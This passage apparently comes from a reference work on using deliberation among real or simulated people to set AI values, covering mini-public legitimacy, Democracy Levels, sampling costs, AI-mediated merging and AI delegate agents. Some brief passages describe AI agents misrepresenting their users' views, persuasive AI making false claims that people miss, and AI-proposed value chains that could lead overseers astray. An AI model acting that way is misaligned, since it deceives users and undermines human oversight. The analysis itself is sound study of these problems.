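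But people usually know a lot about themselves. Suppose that 100 of 500 participants are devout, and that 20 of them want the AI to leave the decision to the girl, along with 280 of the other 400. The verdict then has the support of 300 participants, or 60%. A devout woman who took no part but resembles the devout participants would have had about a 20% chance of agreeing, so she has good reason to expect that she would have disagreed with the verdict.

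Organizers could publish the results for each group, so that people who took no part could see what participants like them concluded and defer less blindly. These estimates would be rough. If 20% of 100 devout participants held a view, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, and it would be wider for smaller groups.

Lafont also argues that accepting a verdict as probably correct isn't the same as agreeing with it: "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." People can support one decision for incompatible reasons, and those reasons determine what else they should believe. For example, an AI might leave the decision to the girl because nobody else has the right to make it, or because a chatbot knows too little about her to give advice. The first reason would still hold for an AI that knew her whole history, but the second wouldn't. Someone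 who accepts only the verdict can't tell from it what the AI should do in that case.

### Trusting people like oneself

Supporters of random selection reply that people can trust a mini-public because its members are ordinary citizens like them. Pow, van Dijk and Marien tested this idea in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (2020). In March 2019, 49 residents of Northern Ireland spent a day in Belfast hearing from experts and discussing whether the region should leave the UK and join a united Ireland. Pow and colleagues described the event to a representative sample of the population, and people who saw the participants as more like themselves also tended to see the mini-public as more legitimate.

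Lafont points out that "like me" can mean many things. Respondents in the study cared whether the group included people who shared the trait most relevant to the issue and people from the opposing camp, as well as ordinary citizens. She adds that a survey can show what people regard as legitimate but can't settle whether it is. The lottery itself may matter less than its supporters expect. In a separate experiment in Northern Ireland, Pow, in *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, found no evidence that changing how a mini-public selects its members affects its perceived legitimacy overall.

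For the girl's question, the relevant traits would probably include religious faith and experience of an unwanted pregnancy. A sample of several hundred people would include some with each, which is a good reason to believe the group heard the relevant concerns. But a believer at home might learn that most of the people like her in the sample were outvoted.

A related reply is that everyone had the same chance of selection. Pow and colleagues suggest that knowing "it could have been me" may strengthen the bond between participants and the public. A lottery is a fair way to share out a role that few people can have, but Lafont argues that people can be politically equal in this way and still have no control over what is decided.

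Many people have no chance to take part in deliberations about AI. A user in Kenya, for example, could not have taken part in Meta's chatbot forum or the moral graph trial. Simulated deliberation gives nobody that chance, so its defenders can't argue that people who took no part could have done so.

### Reading the reasons, and taking advice

Organizers can also publish the participants' reasons along with the verdict. Lafont agrees that this lets other people find out whether they share the majority's view, but says that people who check the reasons are trusting their own judgment and no longer the mini-public's. The mini-public is still useful to them, because its discussion gives them a better starting point than they would have had alone, and they remain free to disagree.

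But few people will read a report on how a developer chose an AI's values, and a frightened girl is among the least likely to. A developer could have the AI explain, when asked, why it answers as it does and what the minority thought. A simulated deliberation could also supply reasons, but they might not have convinced anyone, whereas the reasons recorded from a real deliberation are at least ones that some people gave.

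Lafont herself recommends using mini-publics to inform and challenge public opinion. A minority has stronger evidence than its own conviction if it can show that most of a representative sample adopted its view after deliberating. A religious group that thinks AI models give girls bad advice could use a deliberative poll in this way, although the sample might disagree with it.

Voters can use the same evidence before a referendum, which Lafont supports if it helps them understand the arguments. She objects to voters with no opinion just following the recommendation. In her example, such voters raise support for a proposal from 65% to 80%, which makes the public look much more united than it is. But if voters ignore the recommendation, the referendum records their uninformed opinions and the deliberation achieves nothing.

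There are no referendums on how a chatbot should behave, so a deliberating group's advice goes to a company that voters can't remove and that can set the advice aside without explaining why. Even if the company follows the advice, the public may not accept the result for long. Lafont discusses a proposal by the political theorist Philip Pettit to give control of criminal sentencing to a commission that includes representatives of the public, so that politicians can't exploit anger over a single crime. She argues that this would only postpone the conflict, and that lasting protection comes from a public that has already thought the issue through. Similarly, one widely shared conversation with an AI about abortion could turn people against the rules behind its answers if they had never heard the reasons for those rules.

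### Whether people say they would defer

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 Americans on whether they would accept the results of reflection that went against their own moral beliefs. They ran the survey at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and published it on the forum LessWrong. They recruited participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, through a service that screens for careless answers.

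Respondents first gave their views on eight moral questions. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief within ten years. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said they would keep that view even if there were strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious.

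The researchers then asked whether a good social policy is one that comes from each of seven sources: democracy, world-class experts, maximizing happiness, maximizing consent, friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-meaning experts. Respondents rated these in four scenarios:

1. The survey said nothing about the setting.
2. The policy came from a future society whose members are far more intelligent than anyone today, better educated than professors, and determined to find the best solution.
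3. The future society reached the opposite of the respondent's own view.
4. The future society reached the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion.

Average agreement rose from the first scenario to the second, then fell in the third and again in the fourth. In the fourth, it was still positive for six of the seven sources, all except friends and family. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence that people would accept a process whose outcome they opposed. They suggest that developers align AI to such a process rather than to particular moral beliefs.

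The evidence is weak in several ways, some of which they acknowledge. The sample was not nationally representative, and people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. That tendency may explain why respondents approved of nearly every source, even though experts, voters and a rule of maximizing happiness could easily recommend different policies. Most respondents also expected the results to be a little closer to their own views, so some of the agreement probably came from people who didn't expect to lose. The correlation between this expectation and support for a source was always below 0.5, however, so the expectation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in support.

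An average can also hide opposition from the people whose acceptance matters most. The average score on abortion could be positive even if many people who consider it murder strongly refuse to accept the result.

Respondents considered defeat only in the imagined future, so the survey doesn't show whether they would accept a verdict against them from a few hundred of today's citizens after a weekend online. For real mini-publics, this is the most important gap. Lafont would add that agreeing in advance to obey a process, whatever the outcome, isn't self-government.

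Hobbhahn and Landgrebe intended the survey partly as a test of whether people would let well-meaning AI systems settle moral disagreements, but its questions never mention AI. Respondents were judging a future society in which wise people had actually reflected. That society resembles the conditions in Yudkowsky's proposal more than it resembles a deliberative poll, but the survey is not direct evidence of support for simulated idealization, because someone who would trust the society might not trust a company's forecast of its conclusions. Such a forecast could also differ from what real people would conclude, as happened when the simulated Korean panels all reached the opposite verdict to the real one.

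### How much power a company hands over

In the trials so far, a company or research team decided what to do with the public's answers. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much of a decision passes from such an authority to a public process. They modelled it on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the vehicle. Applied to the rules for answering the girl, the levels would work like this:

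| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | The company asks a public process for advice on a question it has chosen, then interprets the advice as it likes. |
| L2 | The public process writes rules that are ready to use. The company adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria it fixed in advance. |
| L3 | The public process writes rules that the company must adopt, provided they are feasible. |
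| L4 | The company commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the release of a new model. |
| L5 | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes run. |

The levels apply to one kind of decision at a time, so a company could be at L3 for advice about abortion and at L0 for everything else. Ovadya and colleagues don't claim that higher is always better, since a binding commitment to a poor process binds the company to a bad decision. They also assess how representative, informed and deliberative a process is, whether the company can legally and technically bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it.

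Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1, with some hesitation. The public's principles shaped a research model, and Anthropic used one clause to train a model it deployed. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it would reject them, and L3 if it had also promised to adopt the outcome.

Meta's Community Forums are also at L1, because they only inform its policies and products. Meta has gone further with its Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about individual posts. The board's rulings bind Meta, so Ovadya and colleagues place them at L4, but the board's advice on broader policy is at L1. Unlike the forums, the board wasn't designed to represent the public.

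OpenAI has funded experiments through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, and Google DeepMind ran a project called STELA. Ovadya and colleagues list both as early experiments but don't assign them a level. Neither would rise above L1 without a prior commitment to adopt the results.

This assessment dates from mid-2025 and doesn't cover what laboratories have done with public input since then. The questions to ask about any later exercise are whether the company committed itself to the result before seeing it, and who could overrule it. Publishing rules isn't enough. Anthropic's publication of a constitution for Claude in January 2026 let outsiders criticize the text, but didn't by itself give them any power to change it.

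Convening a mini-public and then ignoring its recommendations may leave a government with less political support than not convening one. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire*, Van Dijk and Lefevere report an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with a decision by elected representatives, a mini-public tended to increase political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and to reduce it when the government didn't adopt them. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* cites work in which ignoring the recommendations only erased the gains, and notes that governments often don't implement what mini-publics recommend.

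These findings concern governments, and people may expect less from a company. If the findings also apply to companies, a developer at L1 could lose trust by consulting the public, which gives it a reason to ask only questions whose answers it already likes. A commitment to L2 would reduce that temptation, since the company would have to justify a veto by criteria it chose before knowing the answer.

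The levels describe who has power over the company's decision, but not whether an AI shaped the public's verdict. For example, a mini-public could have binding power at L3 but vote on rules drafted entirely by one AI model, with no option to reject them all. The company would have given up its power, but the verdict would not meet this reference's condition that people can reject what an AI proposes.

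Lafont's objection also applies differently to companies than to governments. She opposes mini-publics that bypass a democracy's citizens, who already have a vote. Citizens have no vote on a chatbot's values, so a binding mini-public would take power from the company's managers rather than from citizens. That is a reasonable argument for L3 over L0, but it doesn't entitle the company to say that the public has agreed to the result, because most of the public would still have had no part in it.

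### Whom the sample leaves out

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a public decision is strongest when a company's choice has substantial effects that other people can't easily avoid. The girl can switch to another chatbot, but her family can't opt out of the advice she receives. Many of these people live in countries that nobody sampled. Collective Constitutional AI and the moral graph relied on Americans, and Meta's chatbot forum covered only four countries. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying recruited people in 32 countries, but including more countries doesn't settle how to combine their answers.

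After deliberation, 54% of Spanish participants in the chatbot forum wanted chatbots to be humanlike, compared with 40% of Germans. Pooling the participants would give the larger country more weight. Collective Constitutional AI instead multiplies the shares of agreement in each group, and its rule could treat the two countries as groups. Humanlike chatbots would score 0.54 × 0.40, or about 0.22. Limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, which more than 70% supported in both countries, would score above 0.49. A developer could reasonably adopt the companionship limit as a common rule and let countries or users choose whether chatbots are humanlike.

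Local rules also have a problem, because each country's majority decides for its minority. In a country where most people want the AI to send the girl to her church, a girl who fears her church may be the one who most needs a different answer.

No lottery can select people who haven't been born, although they may live with the effects of values that developers choose now. Anyone who claims to speak for them is predicting what they will think, which brings even actual reflection closer to simulation. It is safer not to settle questions on their behalf. Ovadya and colleagues note that a process can be binding for a fixed period, such as two years, and an L4 commitment could reopen the rules each time a company releases a new model. Later participants could then overturn the verdict, unless earlier ones had made it too difficult to change.

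Conflict can follow when the same side always loses. In Northern Ireland, unionists, who want the region to stay in the UK, governed alone for five decades after 1921. Pow and colleagues say that this exclusion of nationalists helped create the conditions for violent conflict. The 1998 peace agreement required both sides to share power.

Lafont argues that a majority can't legitimately settle questions about fundamental rights just by outvoting the other side. The losers need a way to contest the decision and reasons they can challenge later. In a democracy, courts can provide both. For an AI, the nearest existing example is Meta's Oversight Board, and a similar body could hear complaints about individual answers and publish its reasons. That body would still need some account of which rights a majority may not override, and people who disagree about abortion also disagree about that.

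Deliberation among real people at least leaves a record of who disagreed and why, which the minority can use to reopen the question. The persona agents that put nearly all simulated Americans on one side of an abortion question would have left most of the minority out of that record.

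## How many people and questions can human reflection handle?

If everyone an AI affects could deliberate about its values, nobody would have to accept a verdict from strangers. Fishkin argues that this is hard because three democratic goals conflict, which he calls a trilemma. The goals are political equality (everyone's voice or vote counts the same), mass participation (as many people as possible take part), and deliberation (people think carefully about the issue and hear the other side). Familiar procedures can achieve two of these goals, but they usually undermine the third.

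Suppose a company wants to know how its AI should answer the Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A vote of all its users would count everyone equally and might include millions of people, but most would vote without much thought. An open online forum would let anyone discuss the question for as long as they liked, but campaigners on both sides would probably write most of the posts. A deliberative poll would give a few hundred people an equal voice and time to think, but leave everyone else out.

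Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day as a way out of the trilemma. On this national holiday, which has never been held, the government would pay voters to deliberate in their local communities.

Even if deliberation could include enough people, other limits would remain. An AI faces far more questions than any group can discuss, companies release new models while groups are still deliberating, and some questions may be too difficult for people to answer without help.

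### How many people a verdict needs

A sample can represent a very large public. As Fishkin (2019) explains in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, its precision depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. When opinion is evenly split, the usual margin of error for a random sample of n people is:

0.98 / √n

A random sample of 500 people has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way, whether they represent five million people or five billion. Halving the margin would take 2,000 people.

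But this precision applies only to the overall result. A worldwide sample of 500 people, drawn in proportion to population, would include about 20 Americans and three or four Kenyans, which is too few to show what Kenyans would conclude. Separate samples of 500 in each of the 193 UN member states would take 96,500 people. So the number of participants needed depends on how many groups the organizers want to hear from separately, and sampling religious minorities within each country would require many more people.

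### What the procedures cost

Deliberative polls take by far the most time in total. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the standard event lasts a weekend, with samples of about 200 to 466 people. Assuming eight hours a day, that is about 3,200 to 7,500 person-hours. The Dallas event lasted four days, and Participedia, a database of public participation projects, counts two of them as deliberation. Meta's online forum on chatbots was shorter, with two sessions of about three hours on separate days, according to Democracy Technologies.

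The table compares these events with the moral graph trial and with one group using the Habermas Machine. The Dallas figures assume eight-hour days, and none of the figures includes the organizers' time or reading at home.

| Procedure | People | Hours each | Total person-hours | Questions | Minutes per person per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph trial | 500 | 0.25 | 125 | 3 | 15 |
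| Habermas Machine, one group | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 15 |
| Meta's chatbot forum | 1,545 | 6 | 9,270 | 38 | 9 |
| Dallas poll | 523 | 16 | 8,400 | 47 | 20 |

All four procedures used roughly 10 to 20 minutes of each person's time per question (last column), which is a surprisingly narrow range. The moral graph trial falls within it because each participant answered only one of the three questions. The polls took thousands of hours because they asked hundreds of people about dozens of proposals. They seem to use the time well, since one briefing and one panel of experts can inform people's answers to many related proposals.

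Computing is cheap compared with paying participants. The moral graph trial used about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per participant, or 17.5 million in total. Even at $30 per million tokens, that would cost $525, less than paying the participants $5 an hour.

If 200 million voters each spent 15 minutes on a single question, the total would be 50 million hours. Mass deliberation is therefore conceivable for a few important decisions, but not for every decision about how an AI should behave.

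### Merging groups in stages

An AI mediator could let more people contribute to a single text, because a language model can read a thousand opinions at once, while human mediators can't combine that many. Checking whether the resulting text is faithful to those opinions is harder. Tessler and colleagues warn that it is already difficult to tell whether a statement summarizing 1,000 opinions rests on opinions the model invented.

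Opinions in the Habermas Machine trials averaged 65 words, so 1,000 of them would come to 65,000 words. One person would need more than four hours to read them all, and would then have to judge whether a paragraph of about 126 words represented them fairly. If all 1,000 participants did this, it would take more than 4,000 person-hours for one question.

Tessler and colleagues propose merging the opinions in stages instead:

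1. The organizers divide 1,000 people among 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine writes a statement for each table.
2. They group the tables into ten clusters of ten, and the machine looks for agreement among the tables in each cluster.
3. The machine looks for agreement among the ten clusters.

This produces 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 statements. A participant can compare her table's statement with the ten opinions it summarizes, her cluster's statement with its ten table statements, and the final statement with the ten cluster statements. This means reading a little over 3,000 words, which takes about 13 minutes. She still relies on other people to check the other tables, but every statement has ten people or ten groups well placed to notice a mistake.

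A view could be lost at the first merge. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 participants think the AI should first find out whether the girl is safe at home. With random seating, about 60 tables would have nobody with this view, 32 would have one person, and only about eight would have two or more. At most tables where the idea came up, it would be one person's suggestion, and the machine could reasonably leave it out. The clusters would then have no record that 50 people had suggested it independently.

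People's reasons can also get lost. Suppose a table agrees that the AI should suggest someone the girl trusts, and Carl again has her pastor in mind. At the next stage, the machine works only from the statement, so it might specify a professional counsellor.

The organizers could reduce both losses by attaching to each statement the number of people who endorsed it and a list of the points it left out. The machine could then add up the lone suggestions at the second stage. But the lists would give participants more to read, and a language model would probably decide which suggestions count as the same.

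The proposal also doesn't specify who votes after the first stage. If all 1,000 people spend 15 minutes ranking and criticizing the statements at every stage, the process takes 750 person-hours. If the machine predicts their votes after the first stage, the process takes 250, but people have approved only the statements from their own tables.

Tessler and colleagues cite research in which summarizing books in sections helped people oversee a model whose input was too long for it to process at once. They also cite evidence that AI-written criticisms help people find more flaws in summaries. They call for real-world tests of merging opinions in stages, since their own trials only included groups of about five people.

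### Sending an AI representative

Participants could save even more time by sending an AI in their place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website that works this way. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges it has enough information. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and may propose one itself. The website uses the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine.

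The deliberations have no fixed end. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents update theirs. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. They can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and it first interviews them about the topic.

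By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each. Few people would have written that many themselves, but the agents' opinions were often alike. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with "Technical safety governance is".

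Only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But agents that people ran on outside systems, probably using a wider range of models, were just as alike as the site's own (0.747). Agents with longer records of their users' views did not write more distinctive opinions either. Low and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' default views may be influencing what the agents write, although their data can't prove it.

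Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting the agent's record affects only future opinions, so the user has to find and fix earlier mistakes one by one, which takes longer the more the agent does for them.

Low and colleagues also compared the site's way of choosing a consensus statement with nine alternatives. No users rated the statements. Language models judged the site's statements the most representative, but also rather vague, scoring them about 2 on a five-point scale of how ready they were to put into practice. Results for the most specific alternative depended heavily on which model judged. It beat a plain summary 26% of the time when a model from OpenAI decided which statement represented the agents better, and 87% of the time when a model from Anthropic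 decided.

Delegating to an agent counts as actual reflection when the user has thought about the question and the agent passes on her conclusion. If Dee has worked out how an AI should answer the girl, her agent can represent her much as a letter would. If she has only told the agent about her church and her children, its opinion about the girl is a prediction of what Dee would say, like the answers of the persona agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews. Her right to correct the prediction makes it her own opinion only if she reads it. The agent is also predicting what she would say without having heard anyone disagree with her, rather than her considered judgment.

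To test how often its agents represent their users' views accurately, the site could choose 100 unsupervised opinions at random, interview each user about the topic for 15 minutes, and compare the user's answers with the agent's opinion. That would take 25 hours of users' time. Even a perfect match wouldn't show whether people change their own minds when agents deliberate for them. Low and colleagues say their platform can't yet show this.

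### From settled questions to new ones

Deliberating groups have so far settled few questions about AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a single Colorado law, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents held the next month, backed by six companies, with 503 people in the US and India. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, though more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalizing an action. They also preferred agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI.

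A company still has to apply these conclusions to particular cases. Suppose the girl asks an agent to book a clinic appointment. The task is medical, so the agent should get approval first. If she is 15 and uses an account her parents pay for, the forum's conclusion doesn't settle whether she or her parents should approve it. Someone at the company has to decide that, and it is the choice that matters most to her.

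One response is to ask people many more questions. If 500 people spent 15 minutes on each of 10,000 questions, the work would take 1.25 million hours and cost about $19 million at $15 an hour, which a large AI company could afford. The company could also spread the work across many people. Fishkin describes how ancient Athens filled its Council of 500 by lot and rotated the members, so that about a third of citizens served at least once, although only free men counted as citizens. With a new panel for each question, 10,000 questions would involve five million people, equal to about one in 50 American adults. Such a programme could ease the trilemma over time, though each person would still deliberate on only one question.

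But no list of questions is complete. The girl's situation alone could have hundreds of variations, depending on her age, her country's laws, her health and what she fears. Someone or something has to extend the verdicts to cases nobody discussed.

In the moral graph demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model selected values for each reply by writing a short phrase about the current context and matching it to a similar phrase in the graph. The model's description therefore determines which of the values people chose will apply. Suppose the girl asks for advice and then mentions that her father has threatened her. If the model describes the context as "seeking guidance", it may retrieve a value about finding mentors and encourage her to confide in her family. If it describes the context as "someone in danger", it may find nothing suitable in the graph, because none of the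 three original questions involved danger.

An outsider can at least see this kind of mistake by reading the phrase, but that becomes harder if developers use the graph for training. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest having people or a language model rate possible answers by how well they follow the retrieved value, and then training a model on the ratings. The trained model wouldn't need to look anything up, so it would leave no record of which verdict it was extending to a new case.

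They concede that a much vaguer instruction, such as giving the "wise" answer, could work, since a capable model may already know which values suit which situation. But they object that nobody could then know what the model's values were, or whether those values were better than average. The fewer cases people settle in detail, the more a developer relies on model judgments that nobody can inspect.

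Developers could measure how well a model extends people's verdicts to new questions by leaving some verdicts out of its training. They might have panels settle 100 questions, train the model on 80, and compare its answers to the other 20 with the panels' conclusions. If its answers matched less often on questions that differed more from the 80, developers would know roughly when to convene another panel. Comparing the model's errors across religious and political groups would also show whose views it extended badly.

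### Questions too hard for people to answer alone

Some questions may need ideas that no participant would think of. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could develop new values and add arrows to the moral graph for people to check. They reason that recognizing a moral insight is easier than having one. They suggest that people could assess a stronger AI's proposals the way participants in the trial judged changes from one value to another that they hadn't made themselves, or could check the work of weaker AI systems that assess those proposals.

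This might work well for situations that are new but easy to understand. A person advising the girl speaks to one frightened teenager, while a chatbot may give similar advice to thousands. An AI could propose that considering how an answer would affect everyone likely to ask is wiser than considering only the most typical person. Nobody has lived by this value as a chatbot would, but people can picture a girl for whom the usual advice is dangerous, and so judge whether the proposal is an improvement.

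A proposal is harder to check when it depends on facts or concepts that people don't have. The trial's participants could compare a story about discipline and curiosity with their own lives. If an AI proposed a new way of weighing the interests of digital minds, they would have no such experience and might have to rely on how convincing the AI's story was. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that that would be a poor guide, since people barely noticed when a persuasive AI made false claims.

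Small errors would also add up. Suppose people wrongly approve one proposed arrow in 20, and an AI builds a chain of 20 arrows from a familiar value to an unfamiliar one. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Each step might look like a modest improvement, even though the participants would have rejected the final value at the start. But sound moral learning might also lead to a surprising value, so surprise alone wouldn't show that something had gone wrong.

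Nobody knows the real error rate, but organizers could estimate it by mixing in arrows they had deliberately made bad, having the AI argue for them as persuasively as for its own proposals, and counting how many people approved them. If many did, the organizers would have reason to avoid long chains. They could also have several companies' models propose arrows from the same starting value, because an AI that chooses which improvements people consider strongly influences which values they end up with.

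Even after careful checking, people might still reject a real insight because it was unfamiliar. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their current graph is limited by how far human moral wisdom has progressed. Requiring human approval for new arrows would keep part of that limit but would leave the decision with people.

### Keeping up with AI releases

Thorough public consultation can be very slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and medical practitioners widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

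Recent forums on AI have been much faster. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced the forum on AI agents for autumn 2025. Participants met in November, and Meta's summary of the findings is dated 17 March 2026, about four months later. The lab plans another forum for later in 2026. But the leading AI companies have been releasing new models within weeks of one another, so a company that relied on yearly forums would release several models between them.

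The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* notes that companies are already deploying agents while people debate how much autonomy to give them, and that "decisions are de facto being made".

Online participants spend only a few hours deliberating. Most of the delay comes from recruiting them, preparing and checking the briefing, and analysing the results. AI could speed up much of this work, and organizers could recruit panels in advance, but the outside experts' review of the briefing would be harder to shorten.

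Verdicts can also be reused for later models. The question of how to answer a frightened girl doesn't change when a company releases a better model, so the company could test the new model against the existing verdict. It needs a new deliberation only when the model can do something earlier participants didn't consider, such as booking the appointment itself or contacting her parents.

For these new abilities, a company could adopt a cautious temporary rule until a panel has met. The November participants preferred that agents get approval before finalizing an action. That would be a reasonable starting point because users can relax the rule later, while an agent that had already told the girl's parents about her pregnancy could not take the message back.
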